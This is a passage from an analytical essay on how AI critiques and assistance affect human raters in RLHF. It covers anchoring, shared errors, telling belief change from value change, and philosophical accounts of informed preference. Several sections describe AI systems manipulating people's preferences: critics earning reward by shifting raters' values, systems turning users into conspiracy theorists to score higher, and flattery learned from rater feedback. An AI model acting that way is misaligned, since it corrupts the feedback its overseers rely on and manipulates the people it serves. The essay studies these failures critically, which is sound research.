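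Showing raters evidence without a verdict may avoid much of this loss. Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw only search results and evidence. On the hard sentences, individuals were right about 75% of the time, but majority votes were right 84.5% of the time because the raters did not all make the same errors.

### Separating evidence from anchoring

Developers should record each rater's verdict before showing any help, so that they can count how many verdicts change afterwards. Deciding first may also make raters think harder, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. But it might make raters defend a bad first answer, so developers need to compare these raters with others who see the help from the start.

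He can then mix in critiques that he knows are wrong. If raters switch after 60% of true critiques and 45% of equally fluent false ones, most of the switching would have happened whether or not the critique was true. The false critiques have to be plausible, and raters need some way to check them, or the test will only measure how well they detect bad writing. Raters might also notice the false critiques and stop trusting all of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, three wrong suggestions at the start had little effect on later verdicts, which is mildly reassuring.

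Critiques of both answers help with selective attention. If the lease rater reads about A's wrong notice period, she should also read that B is dry and omits the late charge. But giving both answers equal space can also mislead, because a critique that lists three faults in each summary may make them look equally bad, even though an error about notice matters more to a tenant than three lapses of style. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested whether showing people arguments for and against a factual claim reduces over-reliance. According to Jain and colleagues, two-sided explanations do reduce it, but they also make people more likely to reject help when it is right.

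The most direct control is to keep the evidence the same and change only the assistant's verdict. One group of raters reads clause 14 with no recommendation, a second reads it with a note that the assistant prefers A, and a third reads it with a note that the assistant prefers B. If 60% choose B in the second group and 80% in the third, the 20-point gap comes from the recommendation. The first group's verdict is closest to what the premise requires, although the choice to show them clause 14 rather than the clause about pets could still have influenced it.

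Even after ruling out anchoring, a developer needs a different test to check whether a critique changed what the rater cares about rather than what she believes.

### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

In their experiment, Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both the answers and the critiques, so that the critiques could draw on any information the model had about flaws in the answers. But any misunderstanding behind an answer would also affect its critique. If a model wrote that one month's notice was enough because it had misread clause 14, it may misread the clause again when it checks the summary.

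Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognise an answer as flawed but cannot or do not explain the flaw in a critique. This gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A critique that doesn't mention the notice period is therefore weak evidence that the period is correct.

Suppose the assistant is still right in 850 of the 1,000 pairs, but now tends to accept the same convincing wrong answers that fool the rater, so both are wrong in 120 pairs instead of 45. The rater still yields to the assistant in 80% of disagreements.

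| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which they disagree | 360 | 210 |
| Reversals | 288 | 168 |
| Reversals from right to wrong | 84 (29%) | 24 (14%) |
| Right verdicts after help | 820 | 820 |
| Pairs on which both were wrong from the start | 45 | 120 |

The rater's final accuracy is the same and her reversals look more trustworthy, but the developer has lost a way to find the remaining errors. If he sends every disagreement to an expert who is always right, he ends up with 955 correct labels when the errors are independent, but only 880 when they are shared. When errors are shared, the rater and the assistant agree on the wrong answer in the other 120 pairs, so he has no reason to send those to the expert.

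Training can then make the problem worse, because the reward model learns from those 120 labels that people prefer the shared mistake. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could harm a model trained on the labels. They did not test this because collecting separate training data with and without critiques would have been too expensive.

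A critic built on a different model may help, but only if its errors differ from the answering model's. A developer can check this by collecting the answering model's common mistakes, such as misread notice periods, and counting how many the critic misses.

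## Telling a corrected belief from a changed preference

A critique can change what a rater cares about even if she checks every quotation in it. This can't happen under the fourth premise, which is that information changes her beliefs about the answers but not how much she cares about features such as completeness and tone.

In the earlier expected-value formula, a change of belief alters the probabilities, p, and a change of values alters what each answer is worth to the rater, v. Some formal models assume that only p changes. In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), a person who learns something adopts the belief closest to her old one that fits the new information, while her attitude to risk stays the same. This assumption is convenient in a model, but it may not hold for a rater who has just read a critique.

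### Two explanations of the same switch

A rater compares two new lease summaries, C and D, each scored from 0 to 1 for friendliness and completeness. C scores 1.0 for friendliness and D scores 0.2. The rater gives 10 points for full completeness and 6 for full friendliness. She thinks C is 0.9 complete and D is 1.0 complete, so she picks C. Then she reads a critique of C and switches to D.

| | Value of C | Value of D |
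|---|---|---|
| Before the critique | 9 + 6 = 15 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 |
| Afterwards, if she learned that C is only 0.4 complete | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 |
| Afterwards, if friendliness is now worth only 1 point to her | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 |

The critique may have listed clauses that C leaves out, or it may only have mocked C's chatty tone until she stopped liking it. As with Summaries A and B, her first choice was a mistake by her own standards only if it was based on a false belief, but the developer sees the same switch either way.

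He can tell the two cases apart by showing her a new pair of summaries with the scores she originally gave C and D. This time he tells her all the scores, so she can't be mistaken about them. If the critique only corrected her belief about C, friendliness is still worth 6 points to her and she picks the friendly summary again, by 15 to 11.2. If it changed her values, she picks the other summary, by 10.2 to 10.

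A margin of 0.2 is very small, however, and people don't choose with perfect consistency. Under the reward-model formula, a rater with her old values would pick the friendly summary 98% of the time, but a rater with the new values would pick the complete one only 55% of the time. So picking the complete summary is strong evidence that her values changed, while picking the friendly one is only weak evidence that they didn't. The test is better if the friendly summary is 0.7 complete, because a rater with the old values then picks it 86% of the time and a rater with the new values picks the complete one 90% of the time.

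He can learn more from a series of such pairs. If friendliness is worth w points to her, she prefers the friendly summary whenever its completeness is above

1 − 0.08w

This threshold is 0.52 when w is 6 and 0.92 when w is 1. The developer can estimate w by varying the completeness and noting where she switches. If he does this before and after the critique, he can see how far w moved.

A rater's belief can also be corrected at the same time as her preferences change. Say she learns that C is only 0.65 complete, and the value she places on friendliness falls to 4 points. She now picks D, by 10.8 to 10.5, although neither change alone would have been enough. With her old values and the correct information, she would still have preferred C, by 12.5 to 11.2. So although she held a false belief and later reversed her verdict, her first choice was not a mistake by her original standards.

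### What can go wrong with the fresh pair

The rater has to believe the scores. If she has just learned that one friendly summary was full of gaps, she may treat a stated 0.9 for another as more like 0.5. She would then pick the less friendly summary, by 11.2 to 11, even though her values hadn't changed. It helps to use summaries short enough for her to check herself.

Stating the scores may also change how much the rater cares about the qualities they measure. *To Each Their Own* (2025), a study of workers who receive information about their peers' performance, includes a model of this effect. In the model, a worker gives less weight to considerations about her peers the vaguer her beliefs about them are, and full weight once she has the information. If raters are similar, a precise score for completeness will make completeness matter more to them. The developer should therefore give the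 same fresh pairs to raters who never saw the critique and compare the two groups.

Some sentences can both correct a belief and change a preference. "Tenants who trusted a chatty summary have lost their deposits" is a factual claim that may be true, but it also pushes the reader to care less about friendliness. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, scores the two kinds of influence separately. An assistant loses 7 points for staying silent about a user's factual error and 3 for using subtle tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer the user away from a value she has stated. This scoring gives an assistant a reason to include the sentence about deposits if it sees it as a correction, but to leave it out if it sees it as a counterargument.

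### Order, persistence and predictability

Developers can also look at how the verdict changes, without building new pairs.

A rater who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule ends up with the same beliefs whatever order she reads the evidence in. If she thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that C mentions the charge for late rent, and one review divides those odds by six while another doubles them, she ends up at 3 to 1 whichever she reads first. A developer can test for order effects by showing half the raters the praise first and half the criticism first. If the raters who read the criticism last choose D more often, something besides the evidence is probably affecting them. But a critique that puts raters off friendliness in either order would pass this test. A sensible rater might also treat the order as evidence if she thinks reviewers put the most serious problem first.

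Asking the rater again later is informative if the developer also checks what she remembers. Suppose that after a month she remembers exactly what C leaves out but prefers C again. The critique then probably changed what she cared about for a while, since the facts alone don't make her choose D. If she has forgotten the facts, the developer can't learn anything about her values from her return to C until he reminds her. If she still prefers D, either her beliefs or her values could have changed, because people can keep new values as long as new beliefs.

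It also matters whether the rater could have predicted the shift. Bayes' rule implies that

expected belief after the evidence = belief before it

The fact-checking tool from the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that Summary A is correct. There is a 26% chance that the tool will flag A, which would lower her confidence to 69%, and a 74% chance that it will clear A, which would raise it to 97%. Weighted by those chances, her average confidence after the check is still 90%. If she expected to be less confident after the check, she should be less confident now.

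No such rule applies to values. Someone may know that an hour with legal documents will leave her impatient with jokes. If a rater can predict that a critique will turn her against C whatever evidence it contains, the critique is more likely to be changing her values or attention than teaching her something.

This rule covers only what the rater herself can expect. A developer who has read the lease knows something she doesn't, so he can predict which way her belief will move. He can also predict the average shift in a group that shares an error. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. A careful check should therefore lower such raters' opinion of those answers on average, and that shift would be a correction even though the developer could predict it.

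### Why a failed test doesn't prove manipulation

People depart from Bayes' rule without anyone's help. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models one way this happens, called motivated reasoning, in which a person gives extra weight to possibilities she would like to be true:

distorted probability of a state ∝ Bayesian probability × f(U)

Here U is how good the state would be for her, and f rises with U. Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that C is complete, and the rater hopes C is complete because she doesn't want to read D. If her hope doubles the weight on that possibility, she will put the chance at 67%. Anyone who knew what she hoped for could have predicted the shift, yet nobody manipulated her. In this model, a change in her values can also change her beliefs, which makes the two even harder to separate.

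*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) adds a penalty for moving far from one's current beliefs. Depending on the size of this penalty, a person may choose to look at evidence that supports what she would like to believe or evidence that disturbs her current view least. A rater whom this penalty makes slow to change her mind might go halfway on a first reading and further on a second, and her second move would be predictable too.

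A manipulator can also pass all of these tests. Suppose a critic lists only C's flaws, all of them real, and the rater doesn't know that it left out D's. She may still update by Bayes' rule, whatever order she reads the flaws in, and remember the result for years. The tests cover only how she handled the information, so the developer has to examine the critic to find out whether someone chose that information to mislead her.

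### Raters who watched a car crash

A rater's beliefs can change her label even when the options she compares stay the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied raters' beliefs about the abilities of the system they are training in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In one of their examples, a rater compares a car that takes a short road along a cliff with one that takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly and worse if it will sometimes swerve, so her label should depend on how well she expects it to drive.

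To test this on people, they showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook safely. Another group saw a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who watched the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who watched the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes would be more cautious than the other about 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

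The analysis covers 46 people per group, out of 259 who took part, and includes only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have affected how confident people felt as well as what they chose. If so, selecting answers by confidence could have produced part of the difference.

The experiment also doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in value. A crash video is evidence that the car drives badly, but by reminding viewers what crashes are like, it may also make them care more about safety in any car. Dandekar and colleagues gauged beliefs by asking people which skills the car should learn and having the language model GPT-4 rate each reply for safety. Replies from people who had seen the crashes scored lower, as they would if those people thought the car drove worse. But GPT-4's instructions were to look for safety concerns, and people would also mention more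 of those if they had only come to care more about safety.

The researchers could settle this with a new comparison, showing the same clips but saying that an experienced human is driving and giving that driver's accident record. If the people who saw the crashes still preferred caution, the video had probably changed what they valued.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters whose values never change, to see how much false beliefs matter. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and some of its moves were random. The simulated raters labelled its paths believing either that it never moved at random or that it did so at its true rate.

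| Share of moves that are random | Average return if raters assume none | Average return if raters assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was clumsy, though only slightly at 30%. At 10%, raters who wrongly assumed the agent was perfect trained a better one. So even information that only corrects raters' beliefs may not produce the most useful labels.

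Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the system really behaves before they label. They distinguish this from manipulation by requiring the footage to be representative, so a developer who hides the system's failures is manipulating the raters. This is a good rule for beliefs because the footage can match the car's true crash rate, but there is no similar figure for how much a rater should care about arriving early.

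### Attitudes after talking to an AI system

Much larger shifts appear in research on persuasion. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, AI systems moved people about 14 points further towards the policy, elite competitive debaters 8.3 points, and laypeople 4.7. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

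Those reversals came after people had received a lot of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims a persuader made strongly predicted how far attitudes moved. This suggests that much of the change in attitudes came from changes in beliefs.

It doesn't follow that the beliefs were true. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Some of these conversations will have replaced one false belief with another instead of correcting it.

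The experiments don't separate belief from value either. The main measure was an average of three ratings of agreement, and agreement with a policy depends on both. For example, someone might come to support a rent cap because she now thinks it would work, or because she now cares more about tenants than landlords. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look like a strong case. A persuader who makes many claims may also be more likely to include one the listener is receptive to, perhaps because it concerns something she already values.

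In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI system to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, which could have raised donations by changing people's beliefs. But donors rated the AI system above the fundraisers on all seven persuasion methods in the questionnaire, including information and emotional appeals, so the ratings don't show whether people gave more because they had learned what the money does or because they felt more for the children.

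Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on a new £1 donation about four and a half months after the original one. The follow-up did not measure what people remembered, so they may have forgotten the facts, or remembered them and stopped caring. A developer who treated the verdict given right after the conversation as the gold standard would have recorded a large change that was mostly gone within a year.

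An experiment on COVID-19 vaccines comes closer to separating the two. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) measured people's beliefs about vaccines and their preferences among them before and after receiving information. Information about a vaccine they had chosen to learn about raised their preference for it by 2.77 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. But a preference for a vaccine, like a preference for Summary D, should change when beliefs about it change. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to work out how far the new beliefs should have moved the preference and see whether it moved further. Even then, any extra movement might come from beliefs they hadn't asked about.

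### Choosing between the earlier and the later self

If a rater's values have changed, the developer has to decide which of her verdicts to train on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, formalizes this choice. In its model, a person's score for an action depends on her "cognitive state", θ, which can change over time and which the AI system can influence.

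In one example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him material that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently values being left alone at 10 points and the material at −100. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he values the material at 100. The totals over three rounds depend on whether they are scored by Bob's current values or his changed ones.

| Who scores each round | Always leave him alone | Always show the material |
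|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is in that round | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises either of the last two totals will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring by the later self, because raters judge a response after it has already influenced them. This may help explain why models learn to flatter people or sound authoritative. Training on one response at a time wouldn't remove the problem, since a single round is enough to convert Bob and score 100 points instead of 10. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that any system that influences the preferences it then satisfies is shaping people rather than serving them.

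Suppose a developer counts every reversal as a corrected mistake and rewards a critic for each one it causes. To get the rater to switch from C to D, the critic can either convince her that C is less than 0.52 complete or lower the value she places on friendliness to below 1.25 points. If C is 0.9 complete, an honest critic can't make the first argument, but it can still earn the reward by criticizing C's tone.

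Scoring everything by the earlier self's preferences would remove this reward, but if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would keep him one. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that used his earlier self's preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

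Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which version of a person's values should count. One uses the values the person would have developed without the AI system, which rules out any improvement the system might make to them. Another treats a single set of values as correct, such as those the person would have without cognitive biases. Using informed verdicts as the gold standard most resembles this approach, and someone still has to justify choosing those values. The most cautious approach allows an action only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as doing nothing. All eight either permit influence that people may object to or forbid so much that the system is hardly useful.

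Adding up the points of the earlier and later selves can't settle whether C or D should win, because the points only describe how each self trades friendliness against completeness. After the critique changed her values, the rater preferred D by only 0.2 points, while her earlier self preferred C by 3.8, so C has the higher total. Multiplying all of the later self's points by 100 would leave her preferences the same, but it would turn 0.2 into 20 and give D the higher total.

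This approach also mixes beliefs with values. A cognitive state includes beliefs, emotions and passing moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from feedback don't separate them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief should count as a change in what someone wants, but they think separating the two will be very hard in practice. A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, which a later section covers, limits what anyone can infer from choices alone. The fresh pair avoids some of this difficulty because the developer supplies the facts.

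### When a changed preference is an improvement

Some influence is welcome, as when people use tutors and therapists partly to change what they care about. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is up and energetic, she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, −100 before and 100 afterwards. Most people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob, so they must be judging by something other than the scores.

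The cause of the change may be a reason to favor one verdict over the other. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) represents a changed preference as a new weight on one feature, as in the C and D example. It suggests judging by the old weights if the person gave in to temptation, and by the new ones if her circumstances changed, for instance through illness or parenthood. By this rule, if a rater starts to care about completeness because she is about to sign her own lease, her new verdict should count. If she turned against friendliness only because a sarcastic critique embarrassed her, her old verdict seems the better guide.

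Another reason is that she wanted to change. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank their own preferences, and *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) builds on his idea to formalize how someone might revise preferences that conflict. A rater might say before reading anything that she is too easily charmed and wishes tone mattered less to her. If friendliness then falls from 6 points to 1, she has already approved of the change. But the developer has to ask her beforehand, because the critique might also change how she ranks her preferences. Even then, her approval may be poorly informed if the change comes from a transformative experience, one whose effect on her she can't fully imagine in advance.

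*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the safeguards should be, including disclosure, ways to undo the change and independent measures of well-being. This seems right for critics that raters use all day. A single critique may barely affect what a rater values, but a thousand critiques that all list friendly prose as a flaw might change it.

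Sometimes the developer doesn't have to choose between the rater's old values and her new ones. With her old values, a fully complete and fully friendly summary would be worth 16 points to her, compared with 15 for C. With her new values, it would be worth 11, compared with 10.2 for D. He can train the model towards that summary without deciding how much friendliness ought to matter.

Where he does have to choose, even if the rater's values have improved, that may be a poor reason to relabel her old verdicts as mistakes. She judges summaries on behalf of tenants, who haven't read the critiques. If she now finds friendliness tiresome after months of reading about its faults, her taste may have improved, but it may also have moved further from the tenants' taste.

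## What a fully informed person would want

When a rater's earlier and later verdicts disagree, a developer could appeal to what she would want if she knew all the facts and reasoned without error. On a full-information account, what she would want in that condition is what is good for her. Gabriel's account of informed preferences applies the same idea to AI systems. If this idea works, an informed verdict matters because it is closer to the one she would give if fully informed, and the developer needn't show separately that each change in the rater was an improvement.

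Philosophers designed these accounts to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. A paid rater has almost nothing at stake in a stranger's lease, so suppose instead that she is a tenant choosing a summary of her own lease.

### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it, and irrational if the process would remove it. The test matters most for things people want for their own sake. If the tenant wants Summary A only because she thinks it is accurate, she will stop wanting it once she reads the termination clause. Her liking for friendly prose in itself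 might or might not survive vivid reminders of what friendly summaries leave out.

Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the result. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that he excluded the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. The critique that mocked Summary C's tone until the rater stopped liking it would break these rules. A recommendation that she followed only because an impressive AI system had made it would also break them.

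Sennett objects that the test counts too many desires as rational. Someone who eats compulsively may know every danger and still want to eat, so his desire passes. Brandt accepted this consequence for desires learned so firmly in childhood that nothing removes them. Sennett suggests that desires might be neither rational nor irrational if information neither weakens nor strengthens them. That seems a better description of a tenant's liking for friendly prose that persists whatever she reads about leases, since the facts haven't shown that she is right to like it.

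The test can also reject a harmless desire. Someone might lose her taste for honey after repeatedly picturing how bees regurgitate nectar to make it. The pictures are accurate, but it would be odd to conclude that she had been wrong to enjoy honey. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related objection that Brandt confuses psychological conditioning with rational deliberation. On this view, his procedure can separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but it doesn't show which desires are rational.

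### Advice from an informed self

On a simple full-information account, a person's true preferences are what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. This fails because someone who knows everything wants no more information, so the account wrongly implies that information is no use to people who lack it. For example, a tenant who knew her lease by heart would not want a summary of it, even though she may need one now.

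Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the problem by asking a different question. He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of her, A+, who knows herself and her surroundings completely and vividly and makes no mistakes about how to achieve her ends. We ask A+ what she would want A to want if she were about to find herself in A's position. A+ needs no further information, but she would want A to seek some. She would also want the tenant to have a good summary.

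In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink them, or at least to act as if he wanted to.

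This version also handles the compulsive eater better. He may still have his craving after learning all the facts, but his informed self can wish that he didn't. This version goes by the desires his informed self would want him to have, which may differ from the desires he would have once informed.

The same change of question would improve some rating tasks. After showing a rater the lease, a developer could ask which summary she would want if she were back in the position of someone who hadn't read it. A rater who answers from her new position may prefer a short summary because she already knows the rest.

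Railton saw that A+ may be unable to set aside her present desires when she imagines being A, and that the information itself may alter the psychology we want to learn about. He thought this called for caution rather than scepticism, since merely reflecting on a preference can change it too. But the problem is larger for a real rater, because A+ by definition knows exactly what uninformed people understand and how they feel, and a real rater does not.

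### The same facts in different forms

Brandt illustrated his test with a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles. The professor should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) argues that this question may have no single answer, because facts can be represented in many ways and the representation affects what a person wants.

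Suppose the new job involves driving for 90 minutes a day. The professor could read that figure, watch a film of stationary traffic, or hear that he would have time for an audiobook every week. All three could be accurate, yet he might take the job after hearing about the audiobook and refuse it after watching the film.

Brandt's requirement that information be vivid doesn't determine which presentation to use, since a film of a beach can be as vivid as a film of a motorway. Even if a person is shown every film, someone has to decide how long he spends on each. A developer also has to choose a presentation when he tells raters that a mistaken notice period costs a month's rent. He can give the sum, compare it with a year's rent, or describe a family who couldn't pay it.

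The objection is strongest when the reasons for and against a choice are nearly balanced. If the new job paid half as much and the professor hated driving, he would probably refuse it however anyone described the commute. Velleman's argument therefore shows that "what she would want if informed" can be incomplete until someone specifies how she gets the information, not that information never settles what a person would want.

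### One judge for many lives

Full-information accounts hold that a person's informed self can, in principle, rank all the lives she might lead, including lives so different that she has no idea how to compare them. Rosati (1995), who calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubts that any one adviser could have the knowledge this requires, as does Sobel (1994) in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*.

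The writer Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* sets out the steps of Sobel's argument. First, if the adviser learns about each life from reports, she may miss what only experience reveals, such as how it feels to have a particular faith or to raise a particular child.

If the adviser lives each life in turn and remembers the earlier ones, those memories interfere with her experience of the later ones. Part of what it is like to spend one's whole life on a remote farm may be never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers ten years in Paris can't experience that.

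The last possibility is that she forgets each life before starting the next. She can then experience every life as it really is, but she never remembers them all at once. If she gives a ranking after each one, someone has to combine rankings made in different states of mind. For example, she might try three lives and like each one best just after living it.

| Life she has just lived | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
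|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Farmer | Surgeon | Musician |
| Surgeon | Surgeon | Musician | Farmer |
| Musician | Musician | Farmer | Surgeon |

She has experienced all three lives, but her verdicts don't identify the best one. By two verdicts to one, farming beats surgery, surgery beats music, and music beats farming. Giving two points for first place and one for second doesn't help, because every life gets three points.

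Several philosophers have replied that Sobel asks too much of the adviser. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, using points to break ties and loops, and accepts that the ranking may be imprecise. People already make rough comparisons like this, even between flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that the adviser needs to live a life to evaluate it, because he doesn't see why knowing what an experience is like should matter to evaluating it. That seems too strong for choices between foods or careers, where what the experience is like is often what the person choosing wants to know.

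A reader of Gwern's reconstruction offers a more modest reply, which is to accept gaps in the ranking. If some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for her, but she could still rank many other lives. Another reader imagines two people who live for a single day. One reads a good book, and the other is beaten up by angry baboons. We can say whose day was better without a complete ranking.

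### Why the informed self should have the last word

Rosati and Sobel both ask why the actual person should follow the adviser's recommendations, even if the adviser could compare every life. The adviser has knowledge and mental powers that no human being has, and acquiring them may have changed her almost beyond recognition. Suppose a shy woman's greatest pleasure is a weekly dinner with two old friends. Her informed self, who knows thousands of exciting lives in full detail, might find the dinners dull and recommend that she travel instead. That would not obviously make the dinners bad for her.

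Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limits idealization removes may help give people their capacity to value things. The woman may treasure the dinners partly because she has little time and few close friends. An adviser with unlimited imagination doesn't share those limits, so she may find it hard to appreciate things whose value depends on them.

Railton partly answers this by requiring the adviser to say what she would want in the woman's actual circumstances, including her shyness and limited time. He also thinks people already give their informed selves some authority. Someone who wonders whether something she wants is good for her usually suspects that she has missed a fact or been carried away by one striking feature. Her doubt would grow if she became convinced that she would reject it with full knowledge.

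This works well for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and would be glad to know about the milk. It works less well for the woman with her dinners, if she has no doubts about them and the adviser's reason is a taste for adventure she doesn't share. Noggle (1999) attributes part of the appeal of desire-based accounts to the fact that getting what we want matters to us. The accounts may lose that appeal if the adviser's wants are quite different from ours.

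Murphy defends a theory that uses a person's actual desires and leaves out the hypothetical adviser. In the original lease example, a developer might lose little by also relying on actual desires. The tenant already wants a summary she can rely on, and the developer can show that A is unreliable without asking what an all-knowing tenant would want.

### Why idealize at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises a more basic difficulty for the view that desires make things good. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery may make it show the wrong time. But if whatever the watch showed became the correct time, there would be no reason to charge it for the sake of accuracy.

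If a summary is good for the tenant because she wants it, her present desire should be enough, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the desire she would have after a course in housing law. If instead the course helps her recognise a good summary, something other than her desire makes the summary good.

In the lease example, the clause requires two months' notice whatever the tenant thinks, so a better-informed reader is more likely to get the notice period right. But if A's tone is good for the tenant simply because she likes it, more information can't show that her liking was inaccurate.

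Some philosophers answer that a theory without idealization would have absurd consequences. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues that if merely disapproving of something made it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken. Moral progress would be impossible and reflection pointless. This is a good reason to want a theory that allows for error, but Enoch could agree and conclude that values don't depend on attitudes.

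Sobel offered a reply that fits desire-based theories better. If desire makes an option good, it should be desire for the option as it really is. The tenant who picks A while believing it accurate wants an accurate, friendly summary, but A is inaccurate. She needs information for her desire to be about A. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continues. Sobel's reply seems convincing as a reason to correct false beliefs about the options, but it gives much less support to other parts of the ideal, such as boundless imagination or vivid knowledge of every possible life.

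Railton can reply differently. On his account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because his informed self desires them. Those same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want for him. Lonnie-Plus is then more like an ordinary watch, and there is a reason to make him accurate. But he is also less necessary, because a doctor who knows that Lonnie is dehydrated can recommend water without first working out what Lonnie-Plus would want.

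### When learning changes the judge

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing information in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives the example of the fruit durian in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses it to explain what Paul calls an epistemically transformative experience, one that teaches a person something they couldn't have learned otherwise. Friends can tell someone who has never eaten durian that it smells like dead rats and that people either love it or hate it, but that person won't know how much they value the taste until they try it.

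Durian poses little difficulty for a full-information account. A person who tries it learns whether she likes it and is otherwise unchanged, so her informed verdict is better than her guess.

Having a child is harder, because it may also be personally transformative. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's definition of such an experience as one that substantially revises a person's core preferences or how she experiences being herself. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that it isn't rational to choose or reject parenthood based on what you imagine having a child would be like.

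Suppose an AI system advises a childless woman on whether to have a baby. A parent knows what parenthood is like, so the developer might treat a parent's rating of the advice as the informed verdict. But if having a child has made the parent care less about her career and more about family, her approval may come from those new preferences as much as from her knowledge. The tests for value change described earlier don't help much here, because they require the developer to state the facts to someone who hasn't had the experience, and Paul argues that the developer can't do this.

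A choice can lead a person to prefer the option she rejected. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines a person who will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. Whichever she chooses, she can report from experience that she would rather have chosen the other life. Bykvist argues that when preferences vary in this way, a theory risks incoherence if it uses a person's preferences to determine which options are better or worse for her and uses her desires to determine which are good for her.

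Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul as saying that people can still decide rationally whether to have a child, but that they can't make an informed, rational choice by imagining what it would be like to have their own child and assigning values to the outcomes. A woman might have other good reasons for her choice, such as her health or income, and an AI system can inform her about those without changing who she is.

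### When the order of learning matters

If A+ is to set a single standard, what she wants shouldn't depend on how she acquired her knowledge. Railton suggested that we can imagine turning A into A+ through a series of small changes in belief. People often know how one new fact would change what someone wants, and we might extend such predictions to full information. He added that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'".

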